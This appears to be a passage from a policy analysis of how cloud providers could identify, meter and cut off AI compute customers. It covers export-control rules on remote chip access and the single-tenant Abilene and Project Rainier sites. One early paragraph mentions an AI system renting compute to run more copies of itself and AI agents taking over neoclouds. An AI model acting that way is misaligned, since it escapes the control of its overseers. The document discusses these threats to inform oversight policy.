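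The argument that a provider can cut off customers is strong on bare metal, since the provider keeps control of the machines. The argument that it can measure their use is weaker. Egan and Heim wrote that a provider could easily identify a customer's total operations because it bills by the hour, but the invoice gives only an upper limit, which can be about three times the real figure. That is accurate enough for choosing whose identity to check, because a mistaken check only means some paperwork for an honest customer. It is much less suitable as evidence that a customer has trained a particular model.

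Egan and Heim admitted that a provider would struggle to verify what customers said about their plans. They suggested starting with the type of cluster, its network and the hours rented, which a bare-metal provider knows because the customer has to specify them in its order. They also recommended continued monitoring for changes, such as when a customer ordered machines for inference but its usage began to resemble training.

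Identity checks would also tell the government which companies were working on the most advanced models, so it would know whom to contact about safety. Egan and Heim added that an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, perhaps to run more copies, and that this would be harder with a provider that dealt only with verified legal entities. Identity checks would not prevent the kind of break-in Ilya Sutskever warned about in 2026, in which AI agents take over neoclouds.

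Egan and Heim borrowed the idea from banking. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. SB 1047 capped the penalty for an operator's first violation at $50,000, a tenth of that amount even before adjusting for four decades of inflation.

Such checks can also become expensive, as they have in banking. US financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim hoped to avoid such costs with a threshold high enough to affect only a handful of models and the few large companies able to host them. The Commerce proposal had no threshold for its identity checks, and BSA complained that a provider would have to examine every customer to find out which ones were foreign. Microsoft had called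 for know-your-customer rules for advanced AI in 2023, so its objections a year later were probably more about the proposal's breadth than the idea of checking customers.

### Constitutional objections

In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that the US Constitution probably lets the government require objective measurements, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long. Lu says that demands for customers' data or for a provider's judgement of their work may be unconstitutional.

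The customer's objection would rest on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A cloud company is private, so the amendment would apply only if the company were acting for the government. Lu argues that a court might find that it was if it had no reason of its own to monitor the customer. The type of rental would therefore matter. CoreWeave reads its servers' sensors to find faults, so it could plausibly claim a reason of its own. AWS and Oracle do not look inside customers' bare-metal servers, and if a law made them start, they could hardly claim one.

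The customer would also have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu thinks that encryption and confidential computing strengthen this claim, because the customer has taken active steps to keep the provider out. The provider's own promises of secrecy also support it. A customer might lose the protection by agreeing to terms of service that permit monitoring, but only if the terms are specific and clear enough to count as consent.

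A government would reply by citing the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they have given to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records, two years after upholding the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping and reporting rules. Banking is therefore a legal precedent as well as a policy model. The government's argument works for names, payments and hours rented, as Lu largely accepts, but not for encrypted content, which the provider holds but cannot read. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to long-term mobile phone location records because they revealed so much about the phone's owner. A customer could argue that detailed power readings, from which an expert might infer a model's design, deserve similar protection.

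The provider could bring its own claim under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Lu thinks reports of routine figures are probably lawful, but sees a problem with reports that require subjective judgement. Lu criticises the Commerce proposal for making providers report on models according to their capabilities without settling how to determine those capabilities. The department could have reduced this problem by defining the models by measurable criteria, such as computing power, which it had mentioned as a possibility. SB 1047 would also have required operators to judge a customer's intentions, but they would have given their records to the attorney general only on request.

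Lu's strongest First Amendment claim is that a law making a provider write software to decrypt its customers' data would compel speech, because computer code is a form of expression. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The government answered that the order concerned what the software did, not any message it expressed, and withdrew the request before the court decided.

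Neither SB 1047 nor the Commerce proposal expressly required a provider to decrypt anything. Decryption would become an issue if a legislature wanted providers to see the jobs on bare metal and ordered AWS, for example, to rewrite its Nitro Card firmware so that staff could read customers' traffic. Requiring customers to report their own jobs would spare the provider from searching them or writing code, and the provider could compare the reports with its invoices. Customers could still object that the reports compelled them to speak or exposed their trade secrets.

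## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department again addressed the foreign customers of cloud companies in November 2026, this time with an export control. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

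A bare-metal lessor can usually tell from its leases and its customers' ownership whether the rule applies, without seeing any jobs. But the rule exempts recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts a website shows each user, and to rely on this exemption a lessor has to know what its customer's chips are computing.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

US export controls apply when a controlled item leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or changes user or use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). A cloud customer receives the results of a calculation, but the chip does not move. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to these controls. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule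 on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The position became much more important in October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The *Financial Times* reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, could no longer buy NVIDIA's A100 chips but could still rent access to them through third parties. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cites that report and notes that Chinese companies could use long-term rentals to train their models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

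In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that sellers already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent was. D:5 is the US list of more than 20 countries under an arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that the requirement applied wherever in the world the chips were going. A seller therefore needed a licence to ship chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre without anyone needing a licence.

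The November rule still does not treat the rental itself as an export, but it attaches the licence to the chips, according to what the data centre will do with them. Wiley concludes that this materially narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it.

The new requirement does not seem to cover renting chips in a US data centre to a Chinese company, because the chips have not left the country. However, the rule's preamble refers to data centres "wherever located".

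### How the licence requirement works

The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it has "knowledge" that they are going into a data centre that will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS reviews applications case by case.

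This requirement depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, regardless of where the data centre is. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) instead described the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

Knowledge has the same broad meaning as in the department's 2024 proposal, so a lessor can't protect itself by never asking who owns a customer. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries.

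Suppose a cloud company in Japan orders 2,000 H100s, and the exporter knows that the buyer has agreed to lease 1,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. The exporter needs a licence before it ships the chips. If the cloud company has no such customer, the exporter can ship without a licence.

A year later, the Chinese subsidiary asks to lease 1,000 of the chips. The cloud company now needs a licence itself, even if the chips stay in the same racks, because the rule treats the new use as a transfer. The licence requirement applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

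The lessor therefore has to keep checking after it signs a lease. A customer might add servers until it passes the threshold, which the lessor would notice in its own records. A Chinese company might also buy a previously independent customer, and the lessor would learn of that only if it regularly checked who owned its customers or required customers to report a sale.

Buying equipment from a foreign manufacturer does not avoid the rule. The export regulations normally exempt some foreign-made products from US control if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. Companies cannot rely on this *de minimis* exemption when they know that a controlled chip inside the product is going to a prohibited use.

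Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot take back chips that are already abroad, so the threat works mainly on operators that want to buy more.

### How many chips the threshold allows

Computing power counts as significant when the aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips exceeds 12 million. TPP, the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power, is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. If the result differs between number formats, the highest one counts.

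The H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so its TPP is practically the same. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about number formats in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill of 2024.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit of 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A customer leasing eight-chip servers could have 94 of them and stay just under the limit, but a 95th would exceed it. NVIDIA's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 or 40,000, depending on the version, so the limit is about 333 or 300 chips. A cluster of 504 GPUs, the size Upstage used for Solar Open, would have a TPP of about 8 million with H100s, well below the limit, and at least 18 million with B200s.

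These numbers are small beside those of the leading labs. The lab with 16,000 H100s has about 21 times the permitted amount. At 35 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. But BIS is also concerned about customers running models that others have trained, and in its preamble it mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A few hundred chips can run a capable model for many users.

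The threshold measures leased capacity, regardless of how heavily the customer uses the chips. This suits bare metal, because a lessor cannot see true utilisation and its estimates of operations can be wrong by a factor of three. The lessor needs only the chip model and the number leased to calculate aggregate TPP. But a customer that rents 760 H100s for a week to process one batch of documents seems to count the same as one that keeps them busy for a year.

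The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Japanese company leased a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Tokyo and 500 in Osaka, each site would be under the limit at 7.9 million TPP, but the total of 15.8 million would be over it if the company linked the sites. The lessor usually builds and runs the connections between its sites, so it should know whether they are linked, although a customer could presumably connect them with its own software.

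It is less clear whether to add several customers' GPUs together. BIS's preamble refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would be under the limit separately but over it together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve customers from the restricted countries, and lists the threshold and the counting method as issues for industry to raise with BIS.

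### What a lessor can establish without seeing a job

The table shows how far a bare-metal lessor could answer each question on which the rule turns.

| Question | Evidence | Can a bare-metal lessor answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power can the customer use? | Chip model and number leased | Yes |
| Are the sites linked? | The lessor's network and contracts | Usually |
| Where is the customer headquartered? | Identity documents and company registers | Yes |
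| Where is its ultimate parent? | Ownership records | Usually, if the customer cooperates |
| Has the lease grown or the owner changed? | Lease records and repeated ownership checks | Yes, if it keeps checking |
| Does another company use the machines through the customer? | The customer's own contracts and login records | Only in part |
| Is the work a commercial recommender system? | The jobs themselves | No |

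The first five questions concern the lease and the company that signed it, so the answers do not depend on who runs the scheduler. An outside investigator could also check most of the answers by comparing invoices with the number of machines in the building, and the customer's ownership documents with public registers.

Indirect access is harder to detect. If a Singapore company leases 100 bare-metal servers and sublets them to a Chinese company, the lessor's only customer is in Singapore. The lessor could require the customer by contract to name anyone else who uses the machines, and it could look at the IP addresses that exchange traffic with the servers. But the customer controls the logins, and an IP address is weak evidence of who employs the person using it. A lessor that provides managed Slurm, as CoreWeave does in Self-Service mode, could examine individual user accounts.

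A lessor needs only account-level and machine-level powers to comply with the rule. It can refuse a lease, limit a customer to 94 eight-chip H100 servers, or take servers back when a customer's ownership changes. It never has to find and stop a particular training run. But a customer without a licence loses its chatbot and scientific computing along with any work that worries BIS.

### The exemption for recommender systems

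The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because BIS says they "do not pose the same national security threat". China has some of the world's largest online retailers and social media companies, so the exemption could cover a good deal of business. Whether it applies depends on the customer's work rather than the customer's identity.

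Suppose a Chinese shopping company wants to lease 5,000 H100s from the Japanese cloud company. The customer will run its own operating system and scheduler, and says it will use the chips only to recommend products. The lease totals about 79 million TPP, more than six times the limit, so the cloud company needs either a licence or good grounds to believe the exemption applies.

The customer's business is some evidence of how it will use the GPUs, since a large online shop certainly needs a recommender system, but several of China's biggest internet companies also develop language models. Many lessors will probably ask for a signed statement and add a lease clause forbidding other uses, since both cost little. But because "knowledge" has a broad meaning, a statement is unlikely to protect a lessor that has reason to doubt it, for instance because the customer's engineers have asked for help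 with a language model.

Measurements from outside the servers would add little. Most experiments with power draw and other telemetry have tried to tell training from inference. Recommender systems and language models do both, so even a perfect classifier of this kind would not show which one a customer was running. The MIT experiments distinguished between types of neural network, but they used sensor readings from inside the servers, which a bare-metal customer controls. Some newer recommender systems also use transformers, the type of network behind language models, which could make the two harder to separate.

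The word "commercial" is also hard to apply because it describes a purpose. A program that ranks videos for viewers and one that ranks people for a security service could perform nearly the same calculations. An inspector with full access to the code might still need to know who uses the results.

A correct answer can also go out of date. The shopping company's scheduler could run a recommender this month and a language model next month on the same servers. The rule's provisions on changes of use would presumably apply, but nothing in the lessor's own records would have changed, including the size of the lease and the customer's owners.

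Mixed use also raises the question of which chips count toward the limit. Suppose the customer used 4,500 of its chips for recommendations and 500 to train a language model. The 500 would total 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If BIS counts only the work outside the exemption, the customer can do this without a licence, but the lessor needs to know the split, which only the customer's scheduler records. If BIS counts all the chips that the customer could turn to other work, the customer is far over the limit. The exemption would then be almost useless on bare metal, where the customer can always change what it runs.

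A lessor that wanted stronger evidence would have to persuade the customer to give up some of the privacy or control that bare metal provides:

- The lessor could run the scheduler, which would show it each job's name, owner and size. A job's name may not describe the work, but unexplained jobs would at least be visible.
- The lessor or an independent inspector could use the baseline method that Scher and Thiergart rated as highly feasible, reading the recommender's code once and then watching for changes in power draw and other readings.
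- The customer could use confidential computing to prove that its chips had run an approved program, and nothing else, throughout the lease.
- The lessor could run the recommender software itself and sell recommendations as a service, with the customer supplying only the data. The lessor would then know what was running because it had installed it.

It may be simplest to apply for a licence and describe the intended use. BIS would then have to judge the customer's statement, and it could see no more of the jobs than the lessor can. But it could make disclosure a condition of the licence, and a customer who wants 5,000 chips might accept a managed scheduler or regular inspections in return.

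An investigator who suspected that a lessor had wrongly relied on the exemption would face the same obstacle. Invoices would show the size of the lease, and company registers would identify the parent. But a Chinese company would hold the scheduler's records, and the US government cannot easily compel it to produce them. BIS would probably depend on a whistleblower, or on the customer publishing a language model that it could hardly have trained elsewhere.

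### Megaspeed and the problem of the dishonest lessor

The rule relies on lessors to check their customers, but one earlier case raised doubts about a data centre company itself. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on NVIDIA chips. According to CyberScoop, former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion in deals between the company and NVIDIA, and some of the chips may have ended up in China.

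These are suspicions and press reports, mostly about chips that may have been physically taken to China, which remote access does not require. The affair nevertheless put pressure on the Commerce Department to act on Chinese companies' use of American chips. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. NVIDIA had reportedly also limited its partners' Chinese customers. A chipmaker can enforce such a limit through its contracts and its choice of buyers, but it has no more access to a bare-metal customer's jobs than the lessor does.

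A separate part of the rule, aimed at physical diversion, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The rule describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment.

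A chip's location is easier to verify than its use. An inspector who can enter the building can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the exporter's records. But the inspector needs the host country's permission, and the visit would not reveal who was using the chips over the network.

The US government's hold over a foreign lessor is mostly economic. It can refuse the lessor more chips, or add it to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and people to whom exports generally require a licence. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter licensing. These penalties could ruin a company that depends on NVIDIA's next generation of chips, but would matter less to one that had already bought all the chips it wanted.

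### Selling chips to China under conditions

In January 2026, ten months before it restricted rentals, BIS relaxed its policy on sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences to export certain advanced chips to China and Macau, and BIS now considers applications case by case. The policy covers the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100 and more memory.

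One condition in the Federal Register text requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from accessing them remotely. Applicants must also list the remote users. Another condition caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers.

The KYC condition resembles the identity checks in the department's 2024 proposal, but a buyer in China does the checking. American courts and auditors can reach an American cloud company that neglects its checks, whereas a Chinese data centre risks mainly the loss of future licences. The condition covers who uses the chips but not what those users run, so the buyer could meet it on bare metal with account records and contracts.

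The Institute for Security and Technology argues that selling H200s creates ambiguity and enforcement problems, and gives China more high-end chips to develop better models. If Egan and Heim were right that renting out a chip leaves the United States with more control than selling it, a government willing to license H200 sales should be at least as willing to license rentals of the same chips in Japan. That remains possible under the two policies because BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, and its decisions will show how it compares the risks.

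### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026. It would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The rental itself could then require a licence, even if no chip crossed a border or was put to a new use.

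The sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519, are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The bill needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. BIS issued the November rule under an existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The difference matters most for machines inside the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill would bring some foreign remote access to American-hosted computing power under export controls, which would close the apparent gap in the November rule. The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis. Latham & Watkins writes that many people saw a gap in the bureau's powers over cloud computing. A company challenging the rule could point out that BIS had said since 2009 that supplying computing power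 was outside its controls.

The bill would not give a bare-metal provider any new way to see its customers' work. An American provider would have to establish the same facts about capacity and ownership as a Japanese one does now. If BIS used its new powers to write another exemption based on the type of work, an American provider would have the same trouble with it.

### Objections and the officials' defence

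BIS says the rule aligns the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. The rule stops Chinese companies from renting abroad, in large quantities and without a licence, chips that suppliers could not sell them without one. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for "closing dangerous export control loopholes".

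The case for regulating chip sales and rentals consistently is strong, because a chip can train the same model whether a Chinese company owns it or rents it, and the old distinction rested on how the law defined an export. This does not mean the restrictions should be identical, since the provider still controls a rented chip and can switch it off.

Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. Operators had reason to think such services were lawful because of the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014. In May 2026, BIS also issued guidance that genuine data centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations need not stop using the chips they had. According to Crowell & Moring, that assurance held only until further notice. An operator that signed a five-year lease with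 a Chinese customer in 2025 now has 90 days to obtain a licence that BIS may refuse.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication, The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's staff will still have to interpret the rule and decide on licences, so companies may reasonably wonder whether those officials know what the drafters intended.

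The rule took effect before the public could comment on it, as an interim final rule can. The government could argue that advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign leases. But comments like those the cloud industry sent on the 2024 proposal might have led the drafters to specify what evidence a lessor needs before relying on the recommender exemption. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but existing lessors need their licences by 17 February, so they will probably have to decide how to treat their recommender customers before BIS responds.

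## Supercomputers built for a single lab in Abilene and at Project Rainier

The November 2026 rule applies to lessors that may have many customers and must identify each one. The providers of the largest AI data centres already know their customer, because they built each site for one lab. Oracle runs a site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI, and Amazon runs a group of sites called Project Rainier for Anthropic. Each provider could physically switch off its whole site but has strong financial reasons not to.

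### Who owns and runs Abilene

Abilene is the flagship site of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme led by OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware reports that Crusoe, a data centre developer, built eight buildings there on a campus belonging to another company, Lancium. Siegler, a technology writer, quotes a press report that names Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital as the site's owners. The two accounts leave it unclear who owns the land.

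Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years. It planned to install about 400,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips there, at a cost of roughly $40 billion, and to lease the computing power to OpenAI. Stargate had put no money into the site.

Oracle therefore rents the building and owns the equipment inside it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centres, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. *Crusoe's Abilene Data Center Campus id Officially Live* (Oladimeji, 2025) described Oracle's cloud division as using the first two buildings "for OpenAI" when they opened in September 2025. Oracle presumably operates the servers and the network, as it does in the rest of its cloud.

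Much less is public about the scheduler. Epoch AI lists only an owner and a user, and a company that "leases computing power" could be offering bare metal, a managed cluster or something in between. Leading labs generally rent bare metal, according to Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, so OpenAI probably runs its own scheduler at Abilene, but this is a guess based on industry practice.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the Abilene site had 824 megawatts of IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. It put the site's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s, supplied by NVIDIA's newer B200 and B300 chips. Tom's Hardware gives roughly 1.2 gigawatts for the finished campus. Cooling may account for the difference, or some of the machines may not have been running yet.

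### Who owns and runs Project Rainier

Project Rainier has a much shorter chain of owners. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, began building the project's Indiana campus, near New Carlisle, in September 2024. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports plans for 30 buildings on 1,200 acres, drawing 2.2 gigawatts. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Rainier covers sites in three states, whereas most clusters of its size occupy one building or a few close together.

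Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The chips are Trainium2, which Amazon designed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 1,037 megawatts and expected it to reach 1,925 megawatts in early 2028. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips in total.

The S-1 prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that the company spent years building (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This software chooses which of Anthropic's jobs run on which chips across several cloud companies, so Anthropic decides whether a job goes to Amazon at all. AWS could still operate a scheduler inside New Carlisle that receives jobs from Anthropic's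 software, much as CoreWeave does for its Self-Service customers, but that seems unlikely given how labs of this size usually rent.

| | Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Land | On Lancium's campus | AWS campus |
| Buildings | Crusoe and Blue Owl, leased to Oracle | AWS |
| Chips | Oracle (NVIDIA B200 and B300) | Amazon (Trainium2) |
| Machines and network | Oracle | AWS |
| Scheduler | Probably OpenAI; unconfirmed | Probably Anthropic, which decides which cloud gets each job |
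| IT power | 824 megawatts | 1,037 megawatts |
| Computing power in H100s | About 1.02 million | About 0.82 million |

### What one tenant changes

On a shared cloud, the provider needs firmware cleaning and network controls to keep customers apart. These precautions matter much less when a site has only one customer, so the provider can give that customer more control. CoreWeave already lets very large customers reach the management controllers of their own servers. A provider that did the same across a whole site would share its most dependable means of switching machines off. It would probably keep its own access, since it would still have to repair the machines and protect its control plane.

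With only one customer, identity checks are trivial. Compute accounting is also simpler, because the site's electricity meter measures only that customer's use. But this doesn't help a regulator much. At peak speed, 1.02 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, in about 28 hours. At 35 per cent utilisation they would need a little over three days, so OpenAI could complete 27 training runs of that size at Abilene in a 90-day quarter. A regulator can therefore assume that the tenant could cross any threshold so far proposed. It would want to know which runs had crossed one and what tests the lab had done on the resulting models, and the provider has no record of either.

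With a single tenant, stopping an account also comes closer to stopping a single job. *Amazon's Constellation of Compute*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown for the possibility that the lab would use all of New Carlisle to build one system. The article describes a plan, but if Anthropic carried it out, AWS could halt that training run by switching off the site, without stopping anything else.

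Both sites seem to run a mix of training and inference. Anthropic says it uses its Trainium2 chips both to train Claude and to serve it to users, and Tom's Hardware reported that the first two buildings at Abilene were running both kinds of work. Switching off either site would therefore probably interrupt a product that millions of people use. Anthropic's orchestration software might be able to send users' requests to another cloud company with spare chips, but those may be hard to find at short notice, since Anthropic tells investors that the market for computing power is "intensely competitive".

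The provider also learns about its tenant by working with it. Anthropic advised AWS on the design of the infrastructure, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*. To plan a network for a customer's training runs, engineers have to know roughly how large those runs will be and how much data the chips will exchange. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and its need for computing power, and may put their own needs ahead of Anthropic's.

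Companies write warnings to investors broadly to cover what could go wrong, so this one does not establish that Amazon has learned anything in particular. It does suggest that a regulator could learn more by interviewing the provider's engineers than by reading its meters. Those engineers would probably be bound by confidentiality agreements, and a regulator would need legal powers to question them.

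### What refusing OpenAI would cost Oracle

OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 per cent of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing power counted in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The count includes about $300 billion in contracts for Oracle, all from OpenAI. Oracle's total revenue was about $57 billion in the financial year to May 2025. Contracts are counted at face value, including sums that are only upper limits, so OpenAI may end up paying much less.

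Oracle relied on that contract when it agreed to 15 years of rent at Abilene and bought the chips. Crusoe and Blue Owl in turn raised $15 billion in debt and equity for the buildings, including $9.6 billion in loans from JPMorgan. If OpenAI left for good, Oracle would presumably still owe the rent, and the lenders would start to worry whether it could pay.

A short interruption would cost far less. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the site at $31.2 billion. If the equipment lasts about five years, each idle day wastes roughly $17 million, and a week wastes about $120 million, or about 0.04 per cent of the value of the OpenAI contracts. Oracle could therefore afford to halt a training run for a week if a regulator ordered it to. Without an order, the more likely reason for Oracle to hold back is the risk of losing its customer over a disagreement about whether the run was dangerous,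 a loss it could not easily afford.

A rejected tenant's machines also might not stand idle. OpenAI and Oracle had discussed expanding Abilene but never finalised the lease. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Microsoft was taking over the project, with two new buildings and a power plant next to the existing campus. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* adds that NVIDIA and Meta had reportedly shown interest first. Computing power is so scarce that Oracle could probably find someone to take over the original eight buildings as well.

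However, Microsoft took over a construction project, which it could fit out with its own chips. A new tenant at the existing site could move in only once Oracle was free of its contract with OpenAI. It would also need time to transfer its data and software, and would have no use for machines that were free for only a week. The prospect of another tenant therefore makes a permanent break less ruinous for Oracle but does not cover the cost of a temporary one. The existing chips at Abilene would suit many customers because most AI software already runs on NVIDIA's hardware. New Carlisle's Trainium chips would suit fewer, though Amazon could use them for its own services.

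The contract could settle much of this by specifying when Oracle may suspend service and who bears the cost. OpenAI has no public securities filing, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of its contract value. A customer worth $300 billion is very unlikely to have accepted Oracle's standard suspension terms unchanged.

### Amazon as Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and creditor

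Anthropic's S-1 gives a clearer view of its relationship with Amazon. Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If it spends less, it owes the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can end the agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

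That last term could make an unjustified refusal of service expensive for Amazon. If AWS cut off New Carlisle because it was uneasy about a training run, without a contractual right to do so, Anthropic could argue that Amazon had committed a serious breach. Unless AWS restored the service, Anthropic could walk away from whatever remained of the $110 billion. A halt required by law would be much safer for Amazon, and AWS's standard agreement expressly allows it to act on government requests.

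If suspension is one of the exceptions to Anthropic's minimum payment, a regulator's lawful order to halt would cost Amazon rent. Otherwise, Amazon could obey and lose almost no rent, while Anthropic would pay for machines it couldn't use. Zinner's account of the S-1 covers payment and cancellation but gives no terms on suspension or acceptable use. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 contracts and other documents attached to the filing, which include financing agreements with Amazon but no contract for cloud services. The companies have blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements they did file. The public therefore can't tell whether AWS's power to suspend Anthropic is broader or narrower than its power over an ordinary customer.

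Amazon depends less on Anthropic's rent than Oracle does on OpenAI's. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculated that Anthropic's spending commitment comes to about 1.5 per cent of Amazon's revenue each year. Amazon's exposure comes from its investments. At the end of September 2026 it valued its convertible notes and preferred shares in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend. If a long shutdown reduced the value of the holding by 5 per cent, Amazon would lose about $12 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's average minimum payment for a year.

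Amazon is also a creditor and a reseller. It has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in financing, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches certain milestones for computing capacity. A long stoppage at New Carlisle might delay those milestones, so Anthropic could lose access to money and machines at the same time. The exhibits omit the capacity figures, so nobody outside the two companies can estimate the effect. More than 100,000 customers use Claude through Amazon's AI platform, Bedrock, so a halt that affected Claude would interrupt a product that Amazon sells.

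Amazon's investment gives it little formal say in how Anthropic behaves. Its agreement caps its ownership at 12 per cent, although Amazon can waive the cap. The front page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon's practical power over a dangerous training run therefore comes from its contract and its control of the machines, but its shareholding gives it a financial reason not to use either.

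As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon has a reason to care about safety, because a serious accident involving Claude would damage its holding far more than a brief shutdown would. But the cost of a shutdown is immediate and fairly predictable, while an accident may never happen, and Amazon would have to weigh the two using information that comes largely from Anthropic. Oracle would have to make the same judgement with less other business to absorb a loss.

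### The provider as a watchdog

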